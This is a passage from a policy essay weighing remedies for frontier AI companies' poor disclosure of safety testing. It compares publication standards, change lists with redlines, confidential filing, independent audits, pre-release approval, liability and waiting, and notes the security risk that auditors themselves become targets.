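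Some of the evidence needed to assess a model's safety is dangerous to release. To judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, an expert may need to read the instructions it gives, and nobody should publish those. Cotra's argument is about loss of control and doesn't apply well here. A few vetted people will have to make the judgment in private, no matter how new their science is.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, takes a position between the two. The signatories call on every frontier AI company to let several independent organisations work inside it, and on those organisations to be open about their methods, findings and access. They also want evaluators to be able to say where they disagree with each other or with company staff, which would help readers recognise when a verdict rests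 on opinion.

Confidential audits carry a security risk because each auditor becomes another target for thieves. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key it used to access public models, and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator with employee-like access at several developers would be a much more valuable target.

### Comparing the remedies

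Lawmakers don't have to accept or reject all five premises together, because each possible remedy depends on some of them more than others.

| Remedy | What it relies on most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publication with a reporting standard | A legal duty can produce usable information | Tests go out of date, and some details are dangerous |
| A list of every material change | Companies won't list all their changes voluntarily | Companies may respond by making vaguer promises |
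| Confidential filing | Officials are the outsiders who most need the information | The public can't tell whether officials act on it |
| Mandatory audits | Outsiders need evidence that companies can't safely publish | Auditors have no agreed standard for some judgments |
| Approval before release | The benefits of stopping dangerous models exceed the cost of delaying safe ones | The regulator must know which results are safe enough |
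| Liability | Companies won't be careful or open enough without a financial threat | Courts usually act after the harm |
| No new rule | New duties would produce little of use or cost too much | Gaps in existing law stay open |

The European experience supports publication only if it comes with a reporting standard. A law could require companies to report the number of attempts, the safeguards in place and the other details that STREAM covers for chemical and biological tests, but let them choose the tests. This would avoid writing today's benchmarks into law and make it harder for companies to publish vague 100-page reports.

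Zhu proposes that companies be required to list changes and to say whether each commitment has become stronger or weaker. Zhu would accept a redline, which marks every edit. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, Anthropic's written notes did not identify two of the five material changes, while the redline showed all five.

Outsiders can do some of this comparison themselves. The Midas Project already runs a website that logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. But outsiders need the old text, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework. The EU's AI Office receives every update from companies that signed the code, so, as Zhu points out, it could measure their unannounced changes under existing law.

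Companies could also technically comply by marking hundreds of trivial edits, which would make an important one hard to find. Requiring them to flag material changes separately would help, as long as the law defined "material". A company might still write vaguer promises so that it had fewer changes to report. Even so, the duty to mark changes is the easiest of the new duties to justify, because it reveals no dangerous information, costs little, and doesn't depend on any theory of how to measure AI risk.

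Filing test results confidentially with officials makes sense when the results would help an attacker. But a hospital choosing a model can't use results filed this way, and the public can't find out whether officials read them. Mandatory audits could partly solve these problems if the auditors published their conclusions. The case for audits is strongest on questions of fact, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised and left its safeguards on during internal use.

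The independent studies do not provide enough support for requiring a regulator's approval before a model is released. Bommasani and colleagues describe how American regulators evaluate the toxicity of pesticides, with conditional approvals and emergency exemptions so that farmers can still protect their crops. Those regulators have long experience measuring toxicity. An AI regulator would have to decide how much help with a virology question is too much, and the studies do not establish that threshold. Someone who thinks the next model might cause an irreversible catastrophe could still reasonably want approval to be required, but that case depends on an estimate of the danger, which cannot be drawn from the finding that companies publish too little.

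Liability lets a company choose its own tests and makes it pay if someone gets hurt. Lawsuits against tobacco companies eventually exposed what the companies knew and led to payments of an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. But the main settlement came in 1998, decades after strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage a company from running a test that might produce a damaging result, so liability works better alongside a duty to test or disclose than as a substitute for one.

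Someone could accept most of the studies' findings and still reasonably prefer to wait before adding new duties. New York's law starts in January 2027, and the European Commission has been able to fine AI developers only since August 2026. In a year or two, lawmakers will know much more about what these laws and California's produce. That is a good reason not to add another general reporting duty now, but a poor reason to delay requiring companies to list their changes. No existing law requires a complete list, so waiting would reveal little about how well one works.
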